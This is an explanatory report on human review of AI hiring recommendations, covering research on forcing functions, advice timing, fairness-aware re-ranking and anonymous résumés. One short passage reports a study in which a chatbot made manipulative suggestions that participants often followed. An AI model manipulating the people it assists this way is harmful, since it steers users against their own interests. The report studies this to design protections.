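An explanation that justifies a recommendation is different from evidence that lets the reader test it. Suppose an applicant for the payroll vacancy writes "payroll certificate, course in progress", and the system wrongly treats the certificate as complete.

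A justification might read, "Strong match. Holds the required payroll certificate and has solid experience." It repeats the system's mistake in confident language, and the recruiter can discover the mistake only by searching the résumé. A chart with a full green bar next to "payroll certificate" has the same weakness.

The evidence would show the requirement next to the applicant's own words, with a link to the passage, for example "Payroll certificate: 'payroll certificate, course in progress' (page 2)". The recruiter can see in a few seconds that the applicant hasn't finished the certificate, without reading the rest of the résumé. This format fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument, because checking a quotation takes far less effort than screening the résumé again. Cecil and colleagues didn't test this format or anything very close to it. They tested highlighted passages and charts that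 rated criteria, but neither showed which passage related to which criterion.

Evidence is harder to provide when the system has found nothing. If it overlooks a certificate issued under an old name, it has no passage to quote. It could instead list the qualifications it found and state that none matched, so that a recruiter who knows the old name would recognise the certificate. Ziadeh and Knoche similarly recommend telling users what a system can locate in a text and what it will probably miss. In the payroll example, this would help only if the employer also let the recruiter see the 40 applicants the system had dropped.

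Accurate quotations can mislead too. If a system quotes only the passages in an applicant's favour, the recruiter sees a one-sided case and may take the quotations as proof that someone has checked the rest. Listing every requirement, including those for which the system found no support, would make gaps easier to notice. It would not help much with a claim such as "good cultural fit", because nothing in a résumé could disprove it.

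## Showing the recommendation before or after the person's own review

Recruiters usually see a system's ranking before reading anything about the applicants. *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020) compared this with having people choose an applicant first and see the ranking afterwards. People who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions and more confident in their abilities, but they did not choose significantly better applicants.

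Their ranking was always right, so they could not test whether deciding first protects people from bad advice. Experiments on other tasks suggest that it does to some extent, but it can also make people reject good advice.

### A ranking before or after the first choice

The 122 participants, mostly students, imagined hiring sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, they chose one of six applicants after listening to roughly one-minute recordings of the applicants describing their experience and skills. Two of the six fitted the job well, two moderately and two badly.

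The researchers randomly assigned 42 participants to work without a ranking and 36 to see one before they heard the recordings. The other 44 made a choice, then saw the ranking and could change their minds. The ranking sorted the applicants into categories A, B and C. Participants did not know how reliable it was.

| | No ranking | Ranking first | Ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an A applicant, round 1 | 76% | 92% | 87% |
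| Chose an A applicant, round 2 | 76% | 72% | 73% |
| Chose an A applicant, round 3 | 83% | 86% | 93% |
| Chose an A applicant, round 5 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Seconds taken, round 1 | 423 | 442 | 466 |
| Seconds taken, round 5 | 277 | 260 | 274 |
| Satisfaction with the decision, round 5 (out of 7) | 5.65 | 5.74 | 5.93 |
| Confidence in own selection skills, before the task (out of 7) | 4.62 | 4.44 | 4.61 |
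| Confidence in own selection skills, after the task (out of 7) | 5.07 | 4.78 | 5.30 |

The ranking may have helped in the first round, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). By the fourth round, nearly everyone chose an A applicant with or without a ranking, so the ranking could improve almost no one's choice. It also did not save a significant amount of time. In the second round, more than a quarter of the people with a ranking passed over both A applicants, so they were clearly not just copying it.

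Participants who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions than the other two groups, by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). Their confidence in their ability to select staff also grew more. This is likely because the ranking confirmed their first choice in 84% of cases, which Langer and colleagues think participants took as evidence that they were doing well. A less accurate ranking would contradict more good choices, and might leave people confused instead of satisfied.

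Recruiters' satisfaction still matters to an employer, because they may work around software they dislike. But recruiters who feel more competent don't necessarily choose better applicants.

### Designs that make people think before accepting advice

Asking for a decision first is one of several designs that psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements as a person decides. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

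In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs for AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs delayed it in different ways:

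- Participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the system was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to request it.

The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
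| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. But on the meals the system got wrong, participants still did much worse than people with no AI.

The designs also did not raise overall accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs reduced reliance on correct suggestions too. Judging from the published averages, when the suggestion was correct, participants chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and 67% of the time with a forcing design. Correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain on meals with wrong suggestions.

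If those rates stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy once a system was right more than about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but it suggests that forcing suits a mediocre system better than a very good one, unless wrong advice does much more harm than right advice does good.

The results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment gives an employer no reason to think that recording a judgement first works better than a 30-second delay.

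### Who benefited and how users rated the designs

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in that group and from 50% to 37% in the other, where the change was not significant.

The strength of the evidence that forcing helped some people more than others depends on the measure. When the system was wrong, forcing raised the share of correctly identified ingredients by 21 percentage points among people with a high need for cognition and by 17 points among the rest, and both gains were significant. The gap was clearer on the harder task of also finding the best replacement, where the gains were 9 and 3 points. Only the 9-point gain was significant, but that does not show that the two groups differ.

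Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than showing the suggestion immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but did not find the task any harder. They trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, though these differences were significant only among people with a high need for cognition, who also seemed to gain most from the designs.

Across all the designs with AI, people who trusted the system more and were keener to use it did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose recruitment software based on its recruiters' satisfaction ratings could easily pick the version with which they catch fewer of the AI's errors.

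### What happens when people see the advice after deciding

A first judgement protects an applicant only if the decision-maker keeps to it when it is right. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that many people changed a correct first judgement after seeing the AI's recommendation.

In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read testimony in three criminal cases and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A supposed AI system agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the last. About half of the participants judged each case before they saw the system's assessment, and the rest judged it afterwards.

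In the last case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. But when the first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or modify it, 43.2% gave the right answer, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2% at the same step.

Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright (10 of the 74 who judged before seeing it and 15 of the 76 who judged only after seeing it). Most of the others who answered incorrectly chose "medium". A recruiter might similarly move a good applicant from "invite" to "maybe" after seeing a low score, and then never return to the applicants marked "maybe".

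Early advice helped in the two cases where the system was right. Among participants who saw the advice before reviewing the cases themselves, 63.2% judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had no advice.

Agudo and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. People predicted most accurately when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's assessment and another afterwards.

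However, requiring more effort from people does not reliably protect them better. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that made manipulative suggestions. Participants with no protection followed 71.7% of the suggestions. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate with no protection.

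Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and resisting a manipulative chatbot is different from judging applicants. But the result is a reason to test a compulsory comment box before adding one to recruitment software. Recruiters may learn to enter any text that lets them continue.

### The same accuracy with different errors

Counting correct decisions can miss an important effect of early advice, because two recruiters can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes.

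In hiring, a hit is a suitable applicant whom the recruiter invites, and a false alarm is an unsuitable applicant whom she invites. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is about 0.84 and Z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 for someone who can't tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, and rises as they get better at it. The decision threshold, c, is negative for someone who says yes readily and positive for someone who needs more convincing.

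Suppose two recruiters each assess 200 applicants, half of them suitable.

| | Lenient recruiter | Strict recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants invited (hits) | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited (false alarms) | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |

Both recruiters are right 70% of the time, but the lenient one invites 120 people and the strict one invites 80. Their accuracy is equal only because half of the 200 applicants are suitable. If only 40 were suitable and each recruiter's error rates for suitable and unsuitable applicants stayed the same, the lenient recruiter would be right 64% of the time and the strict one 76%.

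The columns could also describe one recruiter who is lenient with applicants like herself and strict with everyone else. An audit of her accuracy would find 70% for both groups. But she would invite 60% of the applicants who resemble her and 40% of the others, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. A suitable applicant would have an 80% chance of an invitation in the first group and a 60% chance in the second.

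### Recommendations and support for testing a hypothesis

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures to compare different kinds of AI support. Its 290 participants in Britain looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a theme was present. The sets included words that only seemed to fit the theme. The AI output came from GPT-4, and the researchers calibrated it to be right 70% of the time.

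One group worked without AI. Three groups received a recommendation. The first of these received it alone, the second with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group received no recommendation and used the system to explore the evidence and its ambiguities, which Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven support. For the payroll vacancy, such a screen might show the evidence for and against the hypothesis that an applicant can run a payroll, and leave the decision to the recruiter.

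The threshold differed significantly among the groups, but overall accuracy and sensitivity did not. Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an added explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tool. It was also 0.09 lower with hypothesis-driven support, but that difference was not significant.

So people who had received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed. Benk and Miller infer that experts are just as susceptible to this shift, though their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, not professionals.

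The baseline threshold in the statistical model was 1.16, which is very strict, so the recommendations moved people towards a neutral threshold and not past it. Whether the lower threshold is an improvement depends on which error is worse. An employer that can easily interview a few extra people may want lenient screening, while someone accusing a person of a crime should want strict screening.

The case for hypothesis-driven support is also less settled than the title suggests. Participants who had this support did not differ significantly in their threshold from those without AI, but their threshold was only 0.10 away from that of participants given a plain recommendation, and the paper does not report a direct test of that gap. The clearest difference was that participants took 48.5 seconds per decision with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

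### Whether people learn from the advice

Slower designs might be worth the time if they taught recruiters to judge better on their own. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested for this kind of learning with questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each participant answered three questions about the same fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. The first question measured what they already knew, the second sometimes came with AI support, and the third, asked without support, measured what they had learned.

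The table compares people's improvement from the first question with that of people who received no AI support and learned only whether their answer was right. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 would mean that people corrected all their mistakes.

| AI support on the second question | Improvement with support | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
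| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own decision first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of support helped people answer the current question. Only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning, and Gajos and Mamykina found the same in a second sample. They think people given only an explanation had to work out what it implied, whereas those given a recommendation could just accept or reject it.

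People did not measurably learn from deciding first, even though it makes them think about the question before they see the recommendation. By contrast, participants in Langer and colleagues' experiment, who also decided first, grew more confident.

The result may not carry over to hiring. The system was always right, so the experiment could not test whether people would learn wrong facts from a faulty explanation. The median participant finished in about six minutes, which is too short to test whether the learning lasts. Few facts about applicants are as dependable as a fact about avocados, which applies to every meal that contains one. The exceptions are probably technical facts, such as a certificate's former name.

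Benk and Miller provide only indirect evidence on learning. Sensitivity improved in every group between the training and test phases, and it improved most with hypothesis-driven support. But they don't report a phase in which people who had used the system worked without it. Participants also learned during training whether they were right. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, so they may improve more slowly or not at all.

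### The cost for a recruiter with 200 applications

A ranking saves time mainly by letting the recruiter skip people. In the payroll vacancy, she could read the ten top-ranked résumés in half an hour, but judging all 50 people on the shortlist before seeing their scores would take two and a half hours. A compulsory 30-second wait for each person would add 25 minutes, and she might well spend that time answering email instead of reviewing the résumés.

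Hiding the scores on the shortlist also doesn't make her first judgement fully independent, because she knows the system has already picked these 50 people.

A quicker alternative is for her to judge a random sample of all 200 applications before she opens the shortlist. A sample of twenty would take an hour and would include, on average, five applications from the shortlist, eleven from the tab of other applicants and four that the system dropped. Twenty is too few to measure the system's error rate in one vacancy, but the results would accumulate over many vacancies, and the sample could expose errors of omission that a review of the shortlist would miss.

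Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only for the small share of decisions where it would probably improve the result. This requires predicting accurately where the system and the user will make mistakes. The system's own uncertainty could help, but it would not flag an applicant whom the system had assessed wrongly with high confidence.

### When the first judgement is biased

If the recruiter decides first, her starting point is her own opinion, including any affinity bias in it. Suppose she reads the résumés of the two payroll applicants before seeing their scores, and writes down the hockey player as her choice. The system then correctly ranks the other applicant higher. To follow it, she has to reverse a decision she has put in writing.

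Gajos and Mamykina suggest that deciding first may reduce over-reliance because people become more likely to follow their own judgement, rather than because they combine it carefully with the advice. If so, deciding first would protect a biased first judgement as well as a sound one. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that first judgements aren't very firm, since many participants abandoned correct ones. But people may give up some opinions more easily than others. Agudo and colleagues describe another experiment by Green and Chen in which people followed an algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk.

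Deciding before seeing the recommendation is therefore more useful when the system is more biased than the reviewer. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the bias came from the system, so an independent first choice could have helped. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals already favoured Germans without advice, so having them choose first would probably have preserved that preference.

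An employer could reduce the risk by having the recruiter rate each applicant on each requirement, citing the relevant line of the résumé, instead of naming a favourite. A shared hobby would be hard to cite as evidence of "two years' payroll experience". None of these experiments tested that format, and the recruiter could still read the evidence more generously for applicants she likes.

Recording first judgements also lets the employer see what its recruiters would choose without advice. If a recruiter's first choices already favour one group, the employer can look for the cause in her judgement or in the applicants' qualifications. If she favours one group only after seeing the software's scores, the software is the more likely cause.

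## Balancing the shortlist and hiding applicants' identities

If a recruiter's first judgement is biased, showing her the AI's recommendation later won't correct it. An employer can instead move members of an under-represented group up the list so that she is more likely to notice them, or hide applicants' names and other personal details from her.

Both measures have had mixed results. In one experiment, people chose more women when women appeared higher on the list, but the increase was small when the men had visibly stronger records. In a French trial, firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview applicants from minorities.

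### Keeping a list representative from the top down

Suppose 96 of the men and 64 of the women who applied for the payroll job hold the certificate. Women then make up 40% of the 160 qualified applicants and 40% of the shortlist of 50. The shortlist as a whole is representative, but most of the women could still be near the bottom.

Fairness-aware ranking prevents this by applying the target at every cut-off. Among the first k applicants, the number of women must be at least 0.4 × k, rounded down, and at most 0.4 × k, rounded up. The same limits apply to men, with 0.6 in place of 0.4.

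The system fills one place at a time. If one sex is about to fall below its minimum, the system picks the highest-scoring remaining applicant of that sex. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining applicant whose sex has not reached its maximum. The table shows the rule applied to six men and four women.

| Place | Ranked by score | Fewest women allowed so far | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
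| 1 | Man, 91 | 0 | Man, 91 |
| 2 | Man, 90 | 0 | Man, 90 |
| 3 | Man, 89 | 1 | Woman, 86 |
| 4 | Man, 88 | 1 | Man, 89 |
| 5 | Man, 87 | 2 | Woman, 84 |
| 6 | Woman, 86 | 2 | Man, 88 |
| 7 | Man, 85 | 2 | Man, 87 |
| 8 | Woman, 84 | 3 | Woman, 83 |
| 9 | Woman, 83 | 3 | Man, 85 |
| 10 | Woman, 82 | 4 | Woman, 82 |

Checking every cut-off matters because a recruiter who opens only the first five résumés now sees two women instead of none. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that because recruiters look disproportionately at the top of a ranking, researchers measure its fairness by exposure, which falls with each place.

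The rule takes the employer's definition of "qualified" as given. In this example, 96% of the men but only 64% of the women hold the certificate, so across all 200 applicants, women's selection rate is still 0.67 times men's. If the job doesn't need the certificate, or the software often misses women's certificates, the re-ranked list looks representative but is still unfair.

### LinkedIn's version

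*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn built this rule into Recruiter, its search tool for employers. The system finds the members who meet a recruiter's criteria and scores them by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. It then re-ranks them so that each gender's share of the top results stays close to its share of all the members who met the criteria. If 30% of the matching members are women, the target for women is 30%.

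In 2018, LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, giving re-ranked results to a random half of them. The share of searches that met the minimum for each gender rose from 33% to 95%.

Geyik and colleagues also measured "skew", the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top results to its target share. Average skew for the worse-represented gender in the top 100 rose from −0.259 to −0.011. The paper defines skew with natural logarithms, which means that gender went from about 77% of its target share to 99%. However, the paper's worked example uses base-10 logarithms, which would make the starting figure about 55%.

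The number of messages that recruiters sent, and the number that received a positive reply, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the rule to all Recruiter users worldwide. The test shows that recruiters got more representative lists without measurable harm to LinkedIn's business. But the paper does not report how many of the people recruiters contacted or hired were women, and the number of messages could stay the same even if the people receiving them changed.

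These results are also several years old, and LinkedIn may have changed the rule since the test. It has since published a newer paper on its approach to fairness, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023). A re-ranked list only matters if recruiters use it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters on the Danish job portal Jobindex can skip the recommended candidates and search for themselves.

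### Lists with equal numbers of men and women

In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether the mix of men and women on a list changes whom people choose. More than 4,900 people in the United States took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each read eight invented biographies for one of 14 occupations and picked four people to recommend to a friend.

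The researchers randomly assigned names and pronouns to the biographies and showed them in random order, without AI recommendations. For each occupation, about 100 participants saw a list that was 25% women, another 100 saw one that was 50% women, and another 100 saw one that was 75% women.

With balanced lists, women received about half of the recommendations in most occupations, including 50% for plumbers and 53% for software engineers. In four occupations, the choices differed significantly from what chance would produce:

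| Occupation | Women's share of the four choices | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 60% | 0.67 |
| Nanny | 58% | 0.72 |
| Urologist | 47% | 0.89 |
| Dermatologist | 45% | 0.82 |

The ratios are calculated from the published shares, and the first two favour women. The preference for women gynaecologists was the strongest. Of 100 participants, 16 picked all four women, whereas someone who ignored gender would have a 1 in 70 chance of doing so. Women participants still favoured women gynaecologists and nannies whatever the mix of men and women on the list.

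The results for urologists and dermatologists are less certain. The share of women was the same for urologists as for orthopaedic surgeons, where the result was not significant. The difference came largely from six participants who chose no women urologists, when the researchers expected one or two such participants. The statistical test they used is unreliable when expected numbers are this small.

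Peng and colleagues conclude that balanced lists can correct bias in many occupations. Balanced lists can correct the outcome without necessarily making people less prejudiced. In seven occupations, including plumbing and software engineering, participants chose men and women roughly in proportion to their numbers on the list, for all three gender mixes. They recommended more women from balanced lists because those lists contained more women.

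An employer also could not always produce a balanced list. For example, only about 3% of American plumbers were women, which Peng and colleagues call a pipeline problem. LinkedIn's rule would leave a list of plumbers almost entirely male.

Some of the preferences may also have been reasonable in context. Many participants explained that a friend would want a woman gynaecologist. That is a patient choosing a doctor, which is different from a hospital hiring one on the same basis.

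### Fair rankings and the choices people made from them

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how LinkedIn's rule affects who gets chosen. They took three real lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half.

The 1,079 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, chose four workers in order of preference for each of three jobs. The researchers randomly assigned them to see TaskRabbit's own order, a random order or the fairness-aware order. The target for women was 42%, their share of workers on TaskRabbit. The published rule moves the women to third, fifth and eighth place on all three lists, including one where they had started in the last three places.

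The table shows women's share of the choices. Participants who ignored both gender and rank would have chosen women 30% of the time.

| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fairness-aware order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help | First choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving help | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staff | First choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
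| Event staff | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Fairness-aware ranking significantly increased the share of women chosen, mostly by making a woman the first choice more often. Across all four choices, the gains were only 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Event staff jobs had almost no gap to close. A random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices for every job, which suggests that TaskRabbit's order caused much of the problem.

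The results also depended on how the women compared with the men. On one list, hardly anyone had completed any tasks, and the women's other ratings were similar to the men's. The fairness-aware order raised the share of chosen movers who were women from 11.9% to 21.6% on that list. On another list, most of the men had far more experience, and the share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. The rule could put a woman with 41 completed tasks directly below a man with 395, but participants still saw both numbers.

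Such records can reflect earlier unfairness. Sühr and colleagues cite research in which women on TaskRabbit received fewer reviews than men with equivalent experience. A ranking that brings women more work could narrow that gap over time, but a single round of choices can't show whether it would.

The researchers also swapped the genders, giving three men the same records and places in the ranking that the three women had had. With the fairness-aware order, the men were chosen more often than the women for moving help (30.9% of choices, compared with 28.5%) but less often for event staff (27.6%, compared with 32.4%).

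This is why equal visibility need not lead to equal selection. An applicant's chance of selection is roughly:

chance that the recruiter looks at them × chance that she then chooses them

Suppose the recruiter looks at 90% of the men and 60% of the women, and of those she looks at, she chooses 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Men then have a 27% chance of selection and women 12%, a ratio of 0.44. If re-ranking gets her to look at 90% of the women as well, their chance rises to 18% and the ratio to 0.67. The remaining gap comes from how she judges the applicants she looks at.

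The experiment may understate the effect of re-ranking a long list, because all ten workers fitted on one page. With 50 applicants on five pages, a recruiter might never see some of them unless they were ranked higher. But the researchers chose lists with women near the bottom, so an employer with a more even list should expect smaller gains.

### A French trial of anonymous résumés

Hiding identities affects how the recruiter judges the applicants she looks at. The largest field evidence comes from a French trial summarised in *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

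For ten months in 2009 and 2010, the French public employment service invited firms with more than 50 employees to join an experiment, and 62% agreed. Its staff first picked applicants with the right skills for each vacancy. The researchers then randomly chose whether the employer would see ordinary résumés for that vacancy or résumés without the name, gender, age, address, marital status and similar details. They counted applicants as minority candidates if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

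The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for other candidates with ordinary résumés, and about 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring rates also widened by 3.7 points. The government abandoned its plan for compulsory anonymous résumés in 2015, partly because of these results.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, offer two explanations. The first is that firms chose whether to join, and those that did were already relatively favourable to minority candidates, so anonymity had little discrimination to prevent. It also stopped these firms from giving disadvantaged applicants extra consideration.

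The second explanation concerns bad signals such as gaps in employment, which were more common among minority candidates. An employer who knows that an applicant grew up in a poor neighbourhood may treat a year without work as bad luck. If the résumé hides the address, the employer sees the gap without that context.

J-PAL cautions that a compulsory scheme could have had different effects, because it would have included firms less favourable to minorities. Anonymity should help most where recruiters would otherwise hold an applicant's identity against them. The best-known evidence for anonymity is Goldin and Rouse's study of orchestras, in which they concluded that auditions behind a screen helped women to advance. But an audition provides new evidence of how well someone plays, whereas an anonymous résumé still reflects the opportunities the applicant has had.

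Hiding applicants' identities also prevents a recruiter from noticing that the software has put ten men on the first page of an AI shortlist. An employer that hides identities therefore needs someone else to check the results by group. The software can still re-rank the list using gender data that the recruiter can't see.

### What an anonymous résumé still reveals

Removing a name leaves many other clues, such as the student clubs on Wilson and colleagues' résumés and the sports that swayed Rivera's evaluators. The table lists common clues and possible ways to handle them.

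| Detail | What it may reveal | What it may show about the job | Possible display |
|---|---|---|---|
| School or university | Class, region, sometimes religion or gender | Level and content of training | The qualification and subject only |
| Hobbies and clubs | Class, gender, race, a shared interest | Usually little | Leave out unless a requirement depends on them |
| Career gap | Parenthood, illness, migration | Whether skills are up to date | Total relevant experience, with the applicant's own explanation |
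| Graduation year | Age | How recent the training is | Leave out if a current certificate is enough |

Hobbies are the easiest to remove, because the payroll recruiter hardly needs to know who plays hockey. Schools are harder to remove, because a school's name can help a recruiter interpret a degree, as it did for Rivera's Yale banker.

Given the French results, career gaps need the most care. If the payroll job requires two years' experience, a screen could show "three years in payroll" without a timeline. An applicant could add a line explaining a gap, but that line might reveal what the employer is trying to hide. The applicant is probably the best judge of whether the explanation will help.

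### Judging applicants side by side

Comparing applicants directly may also reduce bias, because the recruiter can judge them against each other instead of relying on a stereotype. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) tested this with 654 American students in a Harvard laboratory.

Some of the students did a maths task or a word-search puzzle in two rounds. Another 554 acted as employers and earned a dollar for each correct answer their chosen worker gave in the second round. The employers knew each worker's gender and first-round result. First-round results predicted second-round results, but gender did not.

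Some employers judged a single worker, a man or a woman, who had given either nine or ten correct answers. They could hire that person or a random worker from a pool that averaged ten correct answers. The other employers saw a man and a woman together, one with nine correct answers and one with ten, and could hire either of them or a random worker.

When employers saw one worker, they favoured men for maths and women for the word puzzle. For maths, they preferred lower-performing men to higher-performing women. When they saw two workers together, the gender gap disappeared and they tended to choose the better performer, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study.

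Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparing candidates prompts employers to think more deliberately. It also gives them more information. For example, an employer who expects men to be better at maths sees that a woman has just done better than a man.

However, the two workers shown together never had the same result. The experiment therefore shows that a visible difference in performance can outweigh a stereotype, but it doesn't show that comparison removes bias between workers who performed equally well. Recruiters also rarely have a single number that predicts performance so well.

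Other experiments suggest that comparing applicants is not enough on its own to prevent bias. Professionals in the European Commission's study saw every pair of applicants side by side, but those without advice still favoured Germans. Participants in Sühr and colleagues' experiment saw the same three facts about all ten workers, and gender still affected whom they chose for moving jobs. Seeing five résumés at once did not protect Wilson and colleagues' participants from biased recommendations.

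Side-by-side comparison is also difficult with many applicants. Fifty people make 1,225 possible pairs, so someone has to decide which pairs to show. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a new recruitment platform where outside experts compare pairs of CVs, and software combines their judgements into a ranking that employers use. According to the paper, unfairness could come from the experts' judgements, the choice of pairs or the method of combining the judgements.

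### Fixing the criteria before comparing

Bohnet and colleagues' employers had one clear criterion, because their pay depended on it. A recruiter usually has several and can change their importance after seeing who benefits. Suppose two payroll applicants have these ratings out of five:

| | Experience | Knowledge of the payroll software | Total if experience counts for 70% | Total if experience counts for 40% |
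|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Applicant B | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Either choice is defensible, so a recruiter who likes applicant A can sincerely decide that experience matters most. This is harder if the software requires her to set the weights before she sees any applicants, and records any later change with her reason for it.

The screen could then show the requirements one at a time. For "two years' payroll experience", it would show the relevant lines from ten résumés together, without names, hobbies or match scores. The recruiter would rate all ten before moving on to the next requirement. She would apply the same standard to everyone within a few minutes, and one impressive detail about an applicant would be less likely to affect that applicant's other ratings.

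This design combines ideas that researchers have mostly tested separately, so an employer should try it on past vacancies first. It also doesn't correct for bad criteria. If the criteria include "cultural fit", for example, setting its weight in advance only makes the preference for similar people more consistent.

### Equal treatment and the recruiter's trust

In the ten-place example, a man with a score of 89 drops from third place to fourth because he is a man. Many anti-discrimination laws restrict treating individuals differently by sex or race, even to correct an imbalance. Geyik and colleagues let whoever uses their method choose the target share, and say that ethical, social and legal considerations should guide the choice. They say the target could come from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment, for example. An employer would have more difficulty defending a target based on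 a voluntary commitment.

One defense of re-ranking is that it corrects a biased score. This is a good defense if women perform better than men with the same score, but an employer needs evidence that they do. Another defense is that re-ranking only redistributes attention and rejects nobody. This is reasonable if the recruiter reads the whole list, but not if she stops after the first page and re-ranking has moved an applicant to the second.

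A third reply is that small differences in score may mean little. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) compares ordinary rankings with "rank sets", which allow for uncertainty about each applicant's place. The two generally agreed poorly. For a payroll implementation specialist job, their overlap was 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

An option with less legal risk is for the software to treat applicants with nearly equal scores as tied and show them in random order, without using anyone's gender. In Sühr and colleagues' experiment, random order brought much of the benefit of the fairness-aware order, although it ignored scores altogether. Shuffling only near-ties would change applicants' positions less, and it would not help a group whose scores are consistently too low.

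Re-ranking may also make recruiters distrust the software. A recruiter who sees a candidate with a score of 86 listed above one with 89 may think the software is faulty and sort the list by score again. If the employer hides the scores and she learns about the adjustment later, she may doubt everything else on the screen. Sühr and colleagues told participants that the computer ranked workers by criteria such as how likely they were to do the job well, and did not mention any adjustment for gender. Their results therefore apply to undisclosed re-ranking.

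Telling recruiters that the list is balanced could weaken the effect if they assume that the women near the top don't deserve their places. It could also strengthen the effect, since some participants wrote that they were already trying to choose men and women equally. LinkedIn published its method and reports that its customers were keen to find diverse candidates. An employer could put a sentence above the list: "Sorted by match, with men and women shown in proportion to their share of qualified applicants." A trial could show this sentence to half of its recruiters to test whether it changes their choices.

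## Recommended candidates on a Danish job portal

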